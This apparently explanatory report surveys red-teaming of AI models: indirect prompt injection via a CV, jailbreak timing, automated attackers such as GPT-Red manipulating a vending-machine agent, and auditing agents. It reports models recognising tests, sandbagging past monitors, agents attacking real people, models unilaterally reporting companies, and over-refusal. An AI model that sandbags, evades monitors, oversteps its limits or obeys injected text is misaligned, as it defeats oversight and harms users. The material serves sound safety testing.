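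Agents are also vulnerable to indirect prompt injection. For example, a job applicant could hide a line in a CV telling the hiring assistant to rank the CV first. The assistant receives the employer's instructions and the applicant's text together, and has no fully reliable way to tell which to follow. One of the 2022 interviewees called this weakness "currently unfixable". Developers have since reduced it, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as significantly more resistant than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the weakness was still common enough in autumn 2026 for Gray Swan to build its largest contest around it.

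Many of the other techniques from 2022 stopped working within a couple of years, partly because the hobbyists published them and developers responded. One interviewee had expected this and predicted that attacks based on real ambiguity about what is appropriate would outlast blunt commands to ignore earlier instructions.

Recent evidence supports him. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested the two models on 7,826 harmful requests with four kinds of automated attack. Disguising a request in a preset way almost never worked, and attacks that adapted to the models' replies accounted for most of the remaining successes. The attackers were AI systems and both models came from one company, so human testers might get different results elsewhere. But the study suggests that testers gain more from reading replies carefully than from collecting known jailbreaks. Known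 jailbreaks are still useful for checking that a fixed flaw hasn't returned, which is why OpenAI reran earlier ones on Astra.

### Ability, safeguards and ordinary use

Testers can use the same prompt in three different tests, depending on which version of the model receives it and what they want to know.

| | Ability | Safeguards | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What can the model do at its best? | Can an attacker get past the protections? | Does the product harm people who aren't attacking it? |
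| Version | Refusals and filters removed | The product as sold | The product as sold |
| Testers' work | Add tools, expert help and computing time | Attack persistently | Act as careless or vulnerable users |
| Common mistake | Taking a refusal for inability | Taking a few refusals as proof that no attack works | Writing prompts that no real user would write |

Testing a model's ability takes more than removing its refusals. AISI spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions around one model, and the model's score on AISI's hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. In 2026 AISI found that letting agents use more computing power also changed how capable they appeared. A low score may therefore mean only that the testers gave up too soon. High scores can also mislead. AISI found cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability, so testers should read how an agent solved a task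 before giving it credit.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 illustrate why a model's abilities should be distinguished from its safeguards. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 is for the public and has extra protections, while Mythos 5 goes to vetted partners without some of them. Anthropic tested the model on ExploitBench, which measures the ability to build attacks on known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. With safeguards off, the model was able to run arbitrary code in more than half of the 41 test environments. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts.

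Someone who tested only Fable 5 might wrongly conclude that the model was mediocre at hacking, when anyone who stole it or found a good jailbreak would have the model's full ability. Testing only Mythos 5 might lead them to announce, also wrongly, that the public could now break into browsers at will.

The results for GPT-6 Astra could cause the same confusion. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a firm that tests models' hacking skills, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and Sol refused 59 percent. So the new model was both more capable and better protected. Multiplying the two figures wouldn't give the remaining risk, because they come from different tasks.

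A model can do well on both kinds of test and still harm ordinary users. Anthropic found Fable 5's cyber safeguards extremely difficult to break, but it also found that the underlying model had become worse in some ways at responding to people who talked about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing the standing instructions on its own site, claude.ai. Those instructions don't automatically protect people who use the model through another company's product, so the other company needs to run its own tests.

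To find such problems, testers have to behave like ordinary users rather than attackers. A tester playing someone in distress might mention a bad week, change the subject and come back to it later. One playing a careless manager might paste in forty CVs and accept the first ranking without reading the reasons. If a model gives dangerous diet advice only after an elaborate jailbreak, testers learn little about what a teenager would see.

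A model can also fail by leaving something out. OpenAI tests for cases where the danger comes from the broader context and the user never makes a harmful request. Suppose an employee says he has been awake for two days and then asks for the quickest route to a distant meeting. A good answer would mention that he shouldn't drive. Testers can also be affected by playing people in trouble for hours, so their employer should plan for it.

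### Sessions with experts

In biology and chemistry, the main difficulty is judging the model's answers. According to Anthropic, its specialists first write down a threat model and probe the system informally. As they learn which questions are revealing, they standardise those questions, and a language model then generates hundreds or thousands of variations.

The specialists may need a lot of inside access. When AISI tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, OpenAI gave the team versions of the model with some refusals removed and unreleased prototypes of the safeguards. OpenAI also switched off individual protections so the team could test the others separately, and let the team read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. The team combined biosecurity experts with people skilled at jailbreaking.

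Experts check whether an answer is correct and whether it leaves out something a beginner would need. For some experiments, AISI has models write laboratory instructions, which an AI judge scores from 1 to 10. A score below 5 means that at least one essential part is missing. AISI has tried some of the instructions in a laboratory to check that the scores reflect what works. It also asks models to troubleshoot experiments, sometimes from photographs like those a beginner might take.

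Hacking is easier to judge, because an attack on a test computer either works or doesn't. AISI tested Mythos 5 on simulated networks, and Anthropic published the results. The model completed an attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts, but never completed one on an industrial control system. AISI concluded that the model could attack small networks with weak security if it already had access to them. That conclusion doesn't extend to large, well-defended networks.

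An accurate answer may not help an attacker much if it is already in a textbook, so evaluators look for *uplift*, the extra help a model gives beyond existing sources. The most direct method is to give one group the model and another only the internet, and compare their work. AISI asked people without specialist training to write instructions for recovering a virus in the laboratory. Those with access to leading models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

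If 20 percent of the internet group had written a feasible plan, an odds ratio of 4.7 would imply that 54 percent of the group with AI did, which is 2.7 times the rate, not 4.7 times. A feasible plan is only part of the work. AISI has separately found that beginners can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help.

Uplift depends on what else is available at the time. Anthropic's draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A model that could find the flaw just before then would have given attackers something no other tool could, but finding it now provides no uplift because every scanner can detect it. The scale also separates skill at hacking from skill at jailbreaking, since an easy-to-use jailbreak may still help only beginners.

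Comparing a model with what is already available is a reasonable way to decide whether its release adds danger, but it can hide how danger grows over many releases. If each company compares its new model with those its competitors have already released, every model may appear to add only a little, even though together they make an attack much easier. Evaluators can avoid this by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do with a search engine in 2022.

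### How long it takes to break a model

AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system covered by its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, so it also measures how long its experts needed to find one. Davies (2025), an AISI researcher, also compares kinds of harm in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*.

| Test | Expert time |
|---|---|
| One leading system, biological misuse | 10 minutes |
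| Another, released six months later, biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| A single model, biological misuse | About 5 hours |
| The same model, other harmful content | About 10 minutes |

AISI measured the increase from minutes to hours by comparing two systems on one of the best-defended subjects. The UK government described it as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations, which makes the progress sound more general than it was. AISI found that some other recent systems could still be broken with basic, widely known jailbreaks. Differences in general ability explained less than 10 percent of the variation in how well models resisted attacks, so models don't automatically become harder to break as they improve. The work a developer put into its defences seemed to matter much more.

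Time-to-break measures how long particular people, with particular knowledge and access, took to find one method that met their standard. In the ten-minute test, the experts used a weakness that was already public, and someone who hadn't heard of it might have needed days. In the longer test, they had to invent an attack, and AISI expects that a novice would have taken far longer. But once an expert has published a jailbreak, a novice may need only a few minutes to copy it.

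The figures are also hard to compare with those from other testers. Entrants in Anthropic's public challenge spent an estimated 3,700 hours and found one universal jailbreak, while AISI broke a different system in seven hours. Most of the 3,700 hours came from people who failed, whereas AISI counted the time of a specialist team that succeeded, so the 500-fold difference doesn't measure how much stronger Anthropic's system was. A useful report would give the testers' experience and access, how many teams tried and how long the unsuccessful ones spent.

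Some newer tests measure cost instead of expert time. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In July 2026, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. Cost is easier to compare, but the estimate depends on which attacks the testers try, and a better method could quickly change the ranking. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks even in the best-defended systems, which may make expert hours a less useful measure.

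### Deciding when to stop

The hobbyists Inie and colleagues interviewed had no clear rule for stopping. They finished when the result seemed good enough, usually after between 15 minutes and an afternoon. That may be fine for a hobby, but it is a poor basis for calling a model safe. A team with a five-hour limit would have reported that AISI's second system had no universal jailbreak, because the experts needed more than seven hours to find one.

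A company should set its stopping rules before testing starts. Once testers have elicited a failure, they can stop when they can repeat it and know roughly how far it extends. With dangerous subjects they should stop earlier, because a complete set of harmful instructions creates a new risk and may add little to the evidence.

Deciding when to stop after repeated failures is harder. A sensible rule is to stop only after a minimum number of hours and a period in which no tester has found a new kind of weakness or a promising partial answer. If testers found both in the last hour, the report should state that the budget ran out while they still had ideas to try. The company can then pay for more time or treat the question as open.

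### When the model recognises a test

All of these designs depend on a model behaving in a test as it would elsewhere, which is becoming harder to take for granted. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 had significant rates of awareness that it was being evaluated, and that the model didn't always mention this in its written reasoning. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent inside one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and worked out a timeline of some of its research, even though the institute had taken steps to prevent this.

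A model that recognises a test may behave more safely than usual, which would make its safeguards and its treatment of ordinary users look better than they are. It could also deliberately do badly on an ability test, which researchers call *sandbagging*. When AISI published its trends report, it had seen models sandbag when told to, but never on their own initiative. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to sandbag, could do so without its monitors noticing.

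A model can also behave worse when it thinks it is being tested. In AISI's incident in July 2026, agents attacked real people, and later simulations suggested that Mythos 5 was prone to deciding that such people weren't real. So a tester can't assume that the true risk is only a little higher than the measured one.

Reading a model's reasoning reveals awareness of being tested only when the model writes it down. Anthropic also looks for signs of this awareness in the model's internal activity, and has tried suppressing them to see whether the model's behaviour changes. It judged that awareness probably hadn't undermined its main conclusions about Mythos 5, but expects the problem to grow. To make its tests more like real work, OpenAI ran Astra through a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding tool.

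Human testers can remove some of the clues that a model is being tested, but this may make their results harder to interpret. For example, two CVs that are identical except for a career break look like an experiment, and an AI hiring assistant might treat them equally for that reason. The tester could put each one in a separate batch of untidy, varied CVs and compare their scores, but she would need many more attempts because the other CVs in each batch could also affect the scores.

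## Using AI systems as attackers

Hiding pairs of CVs among hundreds of others would take a human tester weeks, but a program could do it overnight. In *automated red-teaming*, an AI model writes, refines or judges the attempts to elicit harmful behaviour, and some systems use AI for all three.

### The basic loop

*Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025) describes a framework that most of these systems share. An attacker model writes an attempt, and the target model responds. A judge, usually another AI model, scores the exchange. The attacker then uses the score to write its next attempt.

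The attacker might send the hiring assistant two CVs that differ only in the reason for a career break and ask which applicant is better. The assistant calls both applicants strong, so the judge gives the attempt a low score. The attacker then sends the same CVs and adds that the manager is in a hurry. This time the assistant rejects the applicant who took the break to raise a child, and the judge gives a higher score. The attacker can then vary the jobs and the breaks as a human tester would, but a company can run thousands of these loops at once.

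Some attackers only read the score and start over in the next session. Others are trained with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Training costs more, but the attacker keeps its skill and can use it on the next target.

### Why an attacker repeats itself

Ethan Perez and colleagues pioneered using language models to red-team other language models in 2022. They trained an attacker with reinforcement learning and used a toxic-language classifier as the judge. Attackers trained this way tend to find one attack that works and repeat it.

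Suppose an attacker has two tricks: satire, which succeeds 96 percent of the time, and role-play, which succeeds 60 percent of the time. If it uses each trick half the time, it succeeds 78 percent of the time. An attacker rewarded only for success does better by dropping role-play, and it gets no extra reward for discovering a third trick. Training therefore pushes it towards satire until it does little else, even though a red team is supposed to find all the tricks that work.

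Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tried to solve this problem in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. They first collected a wide variety of goals, then trained an attacker to achieve them in different ways.

### OpenAI's 2024 method, step by step

The researchers generated the goals by giving a language model a few examples and asking for hundreds more. Each goal had an instruction for the attacker and a criterion for judging success. One goal was to make the target urge its user to exercise daily, which is harmless but useful for testing prompt injection. For harmful content, they had a model write goals and criteria based on people's earlier attempts to elicit it, taken from an Anthropic dataset. Few of those attempts would have worked unchanged, but the researchers needed them only for their variety.

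The researchers then turned each criterion into an automatic reward. They gave a language model the target's response and a yes-or-no question, such as whether the text urged daily exercise, and used the probability it assigned to "yes" as the reward. For harmful content, they averaged this probability with a score from OpenAI's moderation tool. They also rewarded the attacker for keeping its first attempt close to an example supplied with the goal, so that different goals would lead to different attempts.

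The attacker still reused its tactics. It might ask for a satirical opinion column about one group of people and then for the same kind of column about another. So the researchers had it make a series of attempts at each goal, and from the second attempt onwards they added a reward for being different:

difference = 1 − similarity to the closest earlier attempt

A program measures similarity by turning each attempt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then comparing the lists. Before the comparison, the researchers removed the part of each list that reflected the goal, which left mostly style. The attacker would therefore earn little reward for a satirical column on a new subject and more for switching from satire to another tactic.

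The attacker could also look original by adding irrelevant text, so the researchers penalised length. They then multiplied the rewards:

total = success × closeness to the example × difference × brevity

Closeness counts only for the first attempt in a series, and difference only for later ones. Multiplying the scores stops the attacker from neglecting one aim to do well on another. For example, an attempt that scores 1 for success and 0.1 for difference loses to one that scores 0.5 on both (0.1 against 0.25), but it would win if the researchers added the scores (1.1 against 1.0).

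The researchers used attackers about the size of GPT-3.5, without safety training, against GPT-4 Turbo. Each attacker made ten attempts at each of 654 goals that it hadn't seen in training. Higher diversity scores mean more varied attempts:

| Attacker | Success rate | Overall diversity | Diversity of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with one example, no further training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Rewarded only for success, as in 2022 | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
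| Varied goals with their own rewards | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| The same, plus the reward for a different style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The full method's attacks succeeded somewhat less often but were much more varied. However, the success rates come from the moderation tool, which flags any kind of harmful content. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether the attackers had achieved their assigned goals, the last two rates fell to 15 percent and about 3 percent. An attacker told to elicit advice on money laundering could still receive up to half of the success reward for eliciting some other harm, and it often did that instead.

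The method worked better for indirect prompt injection, where the yes-or-no question was the only measure of success. The full method succeeded 35 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for simple prompting. Results varied a lot between training runs, and the researchers warned that an attacker can earn its reward by fooling the judge. They also found that high diversity scores can be misleading, because a rival method's attempts scored fairly well but looked much alike to a human reader.

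### Attackers at OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI has since made its attackers much larger. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an internal attacker trained with about as much computing power as some of the company's largest post-training runs (post-training is the stage that turns a raw model into a product). GPT-Red practised against a group of defender models training at the same time. It earned a reward for each valid failure it caused, while the defenders earned rewards for resisting the attack and finishing their original task, so they couldn't win by refusing everything. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks.

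By the end, GPT-Red could break nearly every model OpenAI tried, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used it to write attacks for training GPT-5.6, and the resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on only 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. OpenAI doesn't release GPT-Red because it would also be useful to criminals.

OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on an AI agent from the company Andon Labs that runs a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulated copy and then attacked the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. OpenAI reported the flaws, and new safeguards were in testing when it published the results.

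OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of jailbreaks on biological, violent and cyber subjects, which GPT-Red and other AI attackers had written to break earlier models. OpenAI acknowledges that the set exaggerates Astra's lead over those models, because the prompts were written to defeat them. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training, to check that Astra hadn't just learned to recognise its training material.

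A fixed set of prompts doesn't change in response to Astra's answers, so OpenAI also used attackers that adapt over several messages. In this test, a model passes only if it avoids giving harmful help in all *n* attempts, which is a much harder standard than an average. On indirect prompt injections, for example, Astra resisted 99.79 percent of attacks, up from 96.23 percent. If every attack had the same independent 0.21 percent chance of success, an attacker with 1,000 tries would have an 88 percent chance of getting through at least once.

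Automated red-teaming found universal jailbreaks against the safeguards for GPT-5.6, and OpenAI extended its protections to cover them. For Astra, the company reran earlier jailbreaks as regression tests and added a new round of testing with its latest internal attackers. A company that trains a model against its own attackers and then tests it with related ones may still miss weaknesses that none of them find, so outside testers are a useful check.

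### Agents that stage a whole situation

Some failures appear only in long conversations that involve tools, files and other people. Auditing agents create these situations from a short description. Anthropic released one such tool, Petri, in October 2025.

A researcher gives Petri a *seed instruction*, a paragraph in ordinary language about the situation to test. An auditor model plans the test and plays every role except the target's. It writes the user's messages, invents tools and makes up their results. If a conversation isn't productive, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try something else. A judge model then scores the transcripts for traits such as deception and flattery, and people read those with the worst scores.

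Anthropic used Petri to place models in fictional companies, give them routine work and hide evidence of wrongdoing among the documents. Some models tried to report the company to outsiders. The researchers then changed one detail at a time, which would have taken far longer if they had written each version by hand. Models reported less often when they had less freedom to act or when the company's leaders weren't involved in the wrongdoing. Some models tried to report harmless acts, such as putting sugar in sweets, which suggests they were partly following the pattern of a whistleblower story.

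The first release of Petri tested 14 models on 111 seed instructions. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 more instructions. Two auditor models each ran all 181 on every target model, which produced 362 conversations per target, and three judges scored each conversation. Anthropic warns against reading much into the absolute scores because they depend on which situations the researchers chose to include.

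*Automated Behavioral Audit*, a set of notes on Anthropic's method, describes a larger version that the company uses on its own models, with about 1,150 handwritten scenarios and 2,300 sessions per model. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 regressed slightly on overall misaligned behaviour in its automated audit, so these audits can produce results unfavourable to the developer.

People still do much of the creative work. Anthropic's researchers brainstorm situations, try drafts on several models and rewrite the instructions when the auditor behaves strangely. They sometimes include older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehave more readily, to check whether a situation can elicit bad behavior at all.

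An auditor can also reveal that it is running a test by playing an implausible user. Petri 2.0 has a filter that makes the auditor rewrite unrealistic messages. Together with better seed instructions, it cut the rate at which Claude models recognised a test by a median of 47.3 percent. But the more natural situations also made opportunities for misbehaviour harder to notice, and some models missed them. A lower rate of bad behaviour could therefore mean that a model didn't notice the chance to misbehave.

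Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. It later handed the tool to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that other companies will trust the results. An add-on called Dish can run tests with a model's real system prompt and the software it runs in when deployed. AISI built a more realistic version of Petri that simulates a coding agent working inside an AI company.

### People and machines compared

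The largest comparison of manual and automated attacks comes from Crucible, a website of hacking puzzles run by the security company Dreadnode. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 puzzles. Users who automated at least part of their work on a puzzle solved it 69.5 percent of the time, compared with 47.6 percent for those who worked entirely by hand.

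Two of the puzzles show how the approaches differ. In one, a chatbot guarded a secret database table. An automated session failed 613 times, then succeeded with a request that misspelled the table's name. The chatbot replied that the request broke its rules but printed the contents anyway. In the other, a person got a secret code on the twelfth attempt by turning the request into a riddle game.

The gap in success rates is weaker evidence for automation than it looks. People chose whether to automate, and those who could write a program were probably more skilled or more determined. The researchers also sorted sessions partly by length, labelling those with ten or fewer requests as manual and those with more than 1,000 as automated, so anyone who gave up after three tries counted against the manual approach. The automated sessions also included simple scripts that worked through variations,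 so the study provides little evidence about AI attackers in particular.

OpenAI compared an AI attacker, GPT-Red, with people by having each separately attack GPT-5.1 in a copy of an existing prompt injection contest. GPT-Red succeeded in 84 percent of the scenarios and people in 13 percent. GPT-Red hadn't trained on these scenarios, but it had trained intensively on this type of attack. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the hours or attempts on either side, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from skill rather than persistence.

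*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) explains why it is difficult to compare human attackers with automated ones. Contest entrants range from experts to people who submit the same thing repeatedly, so the average entrant does not represent a dangerous attacker well. A program may also make thousands of times more attempts than a person. Comparing the best people with the best program on an equal budget would be fairer than comparing average success rates.

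Automated attacks clearly cost less per attempt than human ones, but somebody has to check the results. In one automated run in *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026), only 5 of 26 reported findings were real attacks. If automation saves a company a week of testing, much of that week could go to reading false alarms, some of which are upsetting.

Automated attackers are also covering more possibilities than before. *X-AgentRed* (2026) tested a system against four AI agents that can use many connected services. The system found 192 harmful scenarios, compared with 105 and 27 for two earlier systems, and tried about three times as many different tools as the better of the two. People would struggle to test that many combinations.

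AI systems can now invent attacks as well as repeat those people have taught them. An early version of GPT-Red found a new type of attack that imitates a model's own written reasoning, and it worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95 percent of the time. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) compared attack strategies on one of Meta's Llama models. Human-devised strategies succeeded 75 percent of the time, AI-proposed ones 78 percent, and a library combining both 82 percent. These attacks are new methods, but people still supply most of the goals, or at least the examples from which a model writes them.

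People probably keep their largest advantage over AI attackers in finding subtle social harms. The comparisons mostly count failures that a program can verify, such as a leaked code. If an AI judge doesn't recognise a local insult, the attacker gets no reward for eliciting it, so training steers the attacker away from a harm that a native speaker would notice at once. More attempts won't fix this, because the judge will still miss the insult.

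Tests are easier to reproduce with an AI attacker than with a human one, because a company can run the same attacker on every new version of a model. A person gets tired, remembers what worked last time and may have left the company by the next test. But an AI attacker's outputs vary by chance, so testers should save its exact version, settings and prompts, and run it more than once.

### The software around the attacker

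An AI attacker also needs a *harness*, the software that assembles its prompts, gives it tools and passes messages back and forth. *AI Agent Harnesses Can Change Red Teaming Results* (Underhill, August 2026) reports research suggesting that the harness can matter as much as the model.

Lasso Security did the research, and TechTalks' *Why the agent harness matters as much as the model* (2026) gives a fuller account, based partly on an interview with Lasso engineer Michael Sromin. Lasso ran five attacker models in two harnesses, the open-source deepagents and Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK. Each pairing of model and harness attempted each of 20 attacks five times, for 1,000 runs in total. Lasso kept the instructions, targets and tools the same.

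The two harnesses did about equally well on average, but some models' results differed greatly between them. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, won 22 of its 100 runs in deepagents and only one in Anthropic's harness. Anthropic's harness is built for Anthropic's message format, and the layer that translated for Kimi failed so badly that the attacker usually stopped after one message. The harness also affected the defences. A content filter blocked about 20 of GPT-5.4's attacks from deepagents but none on the same tasks from Anthropic's harness, apparently because the requests were formatted differently.

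Kimi's collapse was a compatibility fault, so it doesn't show that one harness is better at attacking than another. *How good is your harness?* gives stronger evidence that the harness affects results. It statistically separated the effects of harness and model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of ordinary computer tasks. Choosing the best harness improved scores about as much as choosing the best model, and some harnesses suited some models better than others. The effect may differ for attacks, but a red team that changes its harness should expect its results to change.

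A team that had run Kimi only in Anthropic's harness might have reported that its targets were nearly secure. To avoid this mistake, testers can read a few logs to check that the attacker kept going after the first refusal. They should also name the harness and its version in the report, and try a second harness if the result will affect a release.

### Why practitioners distrust the tools

Many professional red-teamers still work largely by hand. Eleven of the 15 red-teamers interviewed in China for *Organization Matters* had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the available ones, which they described as inaccurate, poorly performing or unsuited to their needs. One said detecting harmful content often takes human thinking because "robots lack the emotional capacity to understand it".

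Some red-teamers used AI for narrower jobs. One needed large amounts of convincing misinformation to test a model, but could find little of good quality online. He chose the false stories and planned the attack himself, and had ChatGPT rewrite each story in several ways. His colleagues adopted the method. By his account, the red team then began to lead exercises that the larger blue team had dominated.

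The complaint about poor performance no longer applies to the best systems. GPT-Red performs far better than what these red-teamers had, but it is private, so a small company can't use it. Petri is free, but running it well takes computing power and people who can write good scenarios.

Newer tools are easier to adapt to a particular need. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) presents an agent that takes a tester's objective and chooses from more than 45 attack strategies. Its case study took about three hours with a limited set of attacks, and full assessments reportedly take days instead of weeks. But the paper doesn't compare the agent's choice of strategy with an expert's, so a tester with a specialised product can't yet know whether the agent would choose well. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* found that instructions for AI attackers usually target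 harm in general, while those for people are more often specific to a field. When AI attackers suit a product poorly, part of the reason may therefore be how teams instruct them.

Newer systems have done less to address accuracy than the other objections. The 2026 agent still relies on AI judges that share the biases of the models they assess, so its developers keep human review. It is sensible for red-teamers to insist on reading a machine's findings before reporting them.

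One interviewee wanted experts from many fields to write the first examples and principles, which developers could then use to train tools that adapt to each setting. Anthropic's 1,150 handwritten scenarios are close to this, but most companies have nobody to write that many. The company selling the hiring assistant could start with twenty. An employment lawyer and a few parents who have returned to work could describe situations they have seen, and an attacker model could vary the jobs, wording and family circumstances. The lawyer could then read a sample of the results, including some that the judge had marked as harmless.

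## Scoring findings and knowing what they show

The employment lawyer can tell which of the hiring assistant's answers discriminate. Engineers also need the tester's notes to reproduce those answers, and managers need the notes to judge how much the discrimination matters.

### A finding that others can use

A usable finding includes the full transcript, the model's version and settings, the number of tries, the kind of harm, its severity, and whether anyone else got the same result. For the hiring assistant, the record might look like this:

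| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Transcript | Every message in order, with both CVs |
| Version | The 9 November build, filters on |
| Settings | The standing instructions, the available tools and the degree of randomness |
| Tries | The assistant ranked the applicant with a childcare break lower in 14 of 20 new conversations, and the applicant with a travel break lower in 3 of 20 |
| Harm category | Discrimination in hiring |
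| Severity | High, because it could cost people jobs and a busy manager wouldn't notice |
| Reproduced | A colleague got 12 of 20 and 4 of 20 |

Repeated tries make the result evidence rather than an anecdote. If the reason for the break made no difference, a gap as wide as 14 against 3 would occur by chance in about one in a thousand comparisons. But a tester who tries fifty variations has about a 5 percent chance of seeing at least one gap that wide by luck, so it matters that her colleague could repeat the result.

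A failed attempt to reproduce a finding can also mislead. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 20 tries, a colleague who tries ten times has a 60 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. The company should not close the case until someone has tried enough times that the failure would probably have appeared.

A report on a whole exercise needs more than such records. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* recommends that it state at least what resources the exercise used, whether it met the goals set beforehand, what fixes followed and how else the developer evaluated the model.

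### Scoring the request and the answer

Severity scales usually have a few levels, such as critical, high and medium, so that a company knows what to fix first. Two graders will often rate the same conversation differently unless they have agreed on what the levels mean. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, describe the grading rules at Scale AI, a company that tests models for AI developers, businesses and governments.

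Scale's graders give each conversation two scores. The first rates what the user asked for. Graders decide it from the prompt alone, before they read the response, so that the answer doesn't affect how malicious the prompt looks. The second rates how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to supply. For example, someone who receives an explanation of an attack still has to write the code and find a target, while someone who receives working code only has to find a target.

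The two scores together decide the severity, which has three levels: P0 is critical, P1 is high and P2 is medium. When a request is more harmful, a model can fail by giving away less:

| The user asks | The model gives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| For help checking their own code | A working scanner | Medium finding |
| For help against a named target | The same scanner | Critical finding |
| For help against a named victim | A description of a method | Already a failure |
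| How a port scanner works | A refusal | A failure of the opposite kind |

A single score could not separate the two scanner cases, because the answer is the same in both. Scoring by topic would be worse, because an explanation of how ransomware works would get the same score as working ransomware, which can lock a hospital's files.

Some of these judgments are debatable. Many security staff would say that a model that gives them a working scanner for their own code has done its job. Scale also ignores cover stories, so a request gets the same score whether or not it begins "I am a penetration tester". This stops attackers from lowering the score with a lie, but it treats honest penetration testers as if they were lying. A company can set different rules, as long as it sets them before testing starts and applies them to every model.

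To catch requests split across several messages, Scale's graders judge everything the model provided in a conversation as a whole. Three fragments that combine into a working tool count the same as the finished tool.

### Scale's cyber test

In September 2026 Scale sent 1,849 human-written, single-message prompts to six models. The prompts covered eight kinds of attacker capability, such as reconnaissance and data theft, and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. An AI judge counted a response as a violation if it was useful for an attack and specific enough to act on.

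The leading open-weight model produced a violation on 44 percent of the prompts (about 810). Every closed frontier model produced violations on less than 16 percent (fewer than 300), and the two best did so on less than 1 percent (at most 18).

Chance can't explain differences that large, but the test leaves out much of what an attacker would do. Each prompt was a single message, so a model that refuses nearly all of them might still comply over a long conversation. Oathout and colleagues recommend testing a model as a coding agent that writes and runs code, since attackers use it that way. They also recommend having cyber experts judge what it builds.

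A model can also achieve a low violation rate by being unhelpful. One that refused all 1,849 prompts would score a perfect zero but be useless to the developers, students and defenders who, according to Scale, make up the overwhelming majority of people asking for this kind of help. Scale therefore counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure.

To catch such refusals, its testers write four prompts on the same topic and check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. For example, they could ask about cracking passwords while posing as a student, an administrator checking her own company's accounts, someone who gives no reason, and someone who wants to read a former partner's email. A good model would help the student and the administrator and refuse the former partner. Testers could reasonably disagree about the person who gives no reason.

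Oathout and colleagues argue that refusing a developer who asks how a port scanner works protects no one, because an attacker can get the answer from a more permissive model. The argument is convincing for port scanners but much less so for attacks that only the strongest models can help with, because the attacker can't get that help elsewhere.

Chemistry has the same difficulty because one answer can help a legitimate researcher or a poisoner. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes a benchmark that Scale built with advice from US government specialists to test how models handle such questions. Sehwag also notes that safeguards must be balanced against the beneficial uses they might block.

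### When people disagree about a finding

Written rules reduce disagreement among reviewers but don't eliminate it. When reviewers reread some of the attacks that Anthropic collected in 2022, their agreement on a five-point scale was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect. Some disagreement comes from tiredness or a vague rule, and a company can fix it by giving reviewers rest or rewording the rule. But reviewers also disagree because they know different things or have had different experiences, and a company that averages their scores loses that information.

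Suppose ten people rate a chatbot's joke about a religious minority, and two of them belong to that minority. Both say the joke is hateful, and the other eight see nothing wrong. A majority vote would record the joke as harmless. If the report gave each group's votes separately, the developer would see that both raters from the minority found the joke hateful and none of the others did.

Google DeepMind's 2024 STAR study was designed to account for this problem. The researchers assembled each red-teamer's instructions from fixed parts, such as the rule to attack and the demographic group to target, so that the attacks covered the possibilities more evenly. They then matched raters to the groups discussed, and these raters proved more sensitive to the harm than others. When raters disagreed, an arbitrator considered their reasoning as well as their scores, because the researchers saw disagreement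 as useful information.

Raters' greater sensitivity doesn't mean their ratings are more accurate, since there is no correct answer to check them against. Members of a group also disagree with one another, so one matched rater can't represent the whole group. But if a company wants to know whether its chatbot insults a group of people, members of that group are the obvious people to ask. To find out whether instructions for a chemical reaction would work, it needs a chemist, whatever their background.

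The problem affects most published research on red-teaming. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* examined 104 papers and found that 83 dealt wholly or partly with dissentive risks, meaning risks on which people disagree. A success rate from one of these papers depends partly on whose opinion the researchers used.

### When the judge is a model

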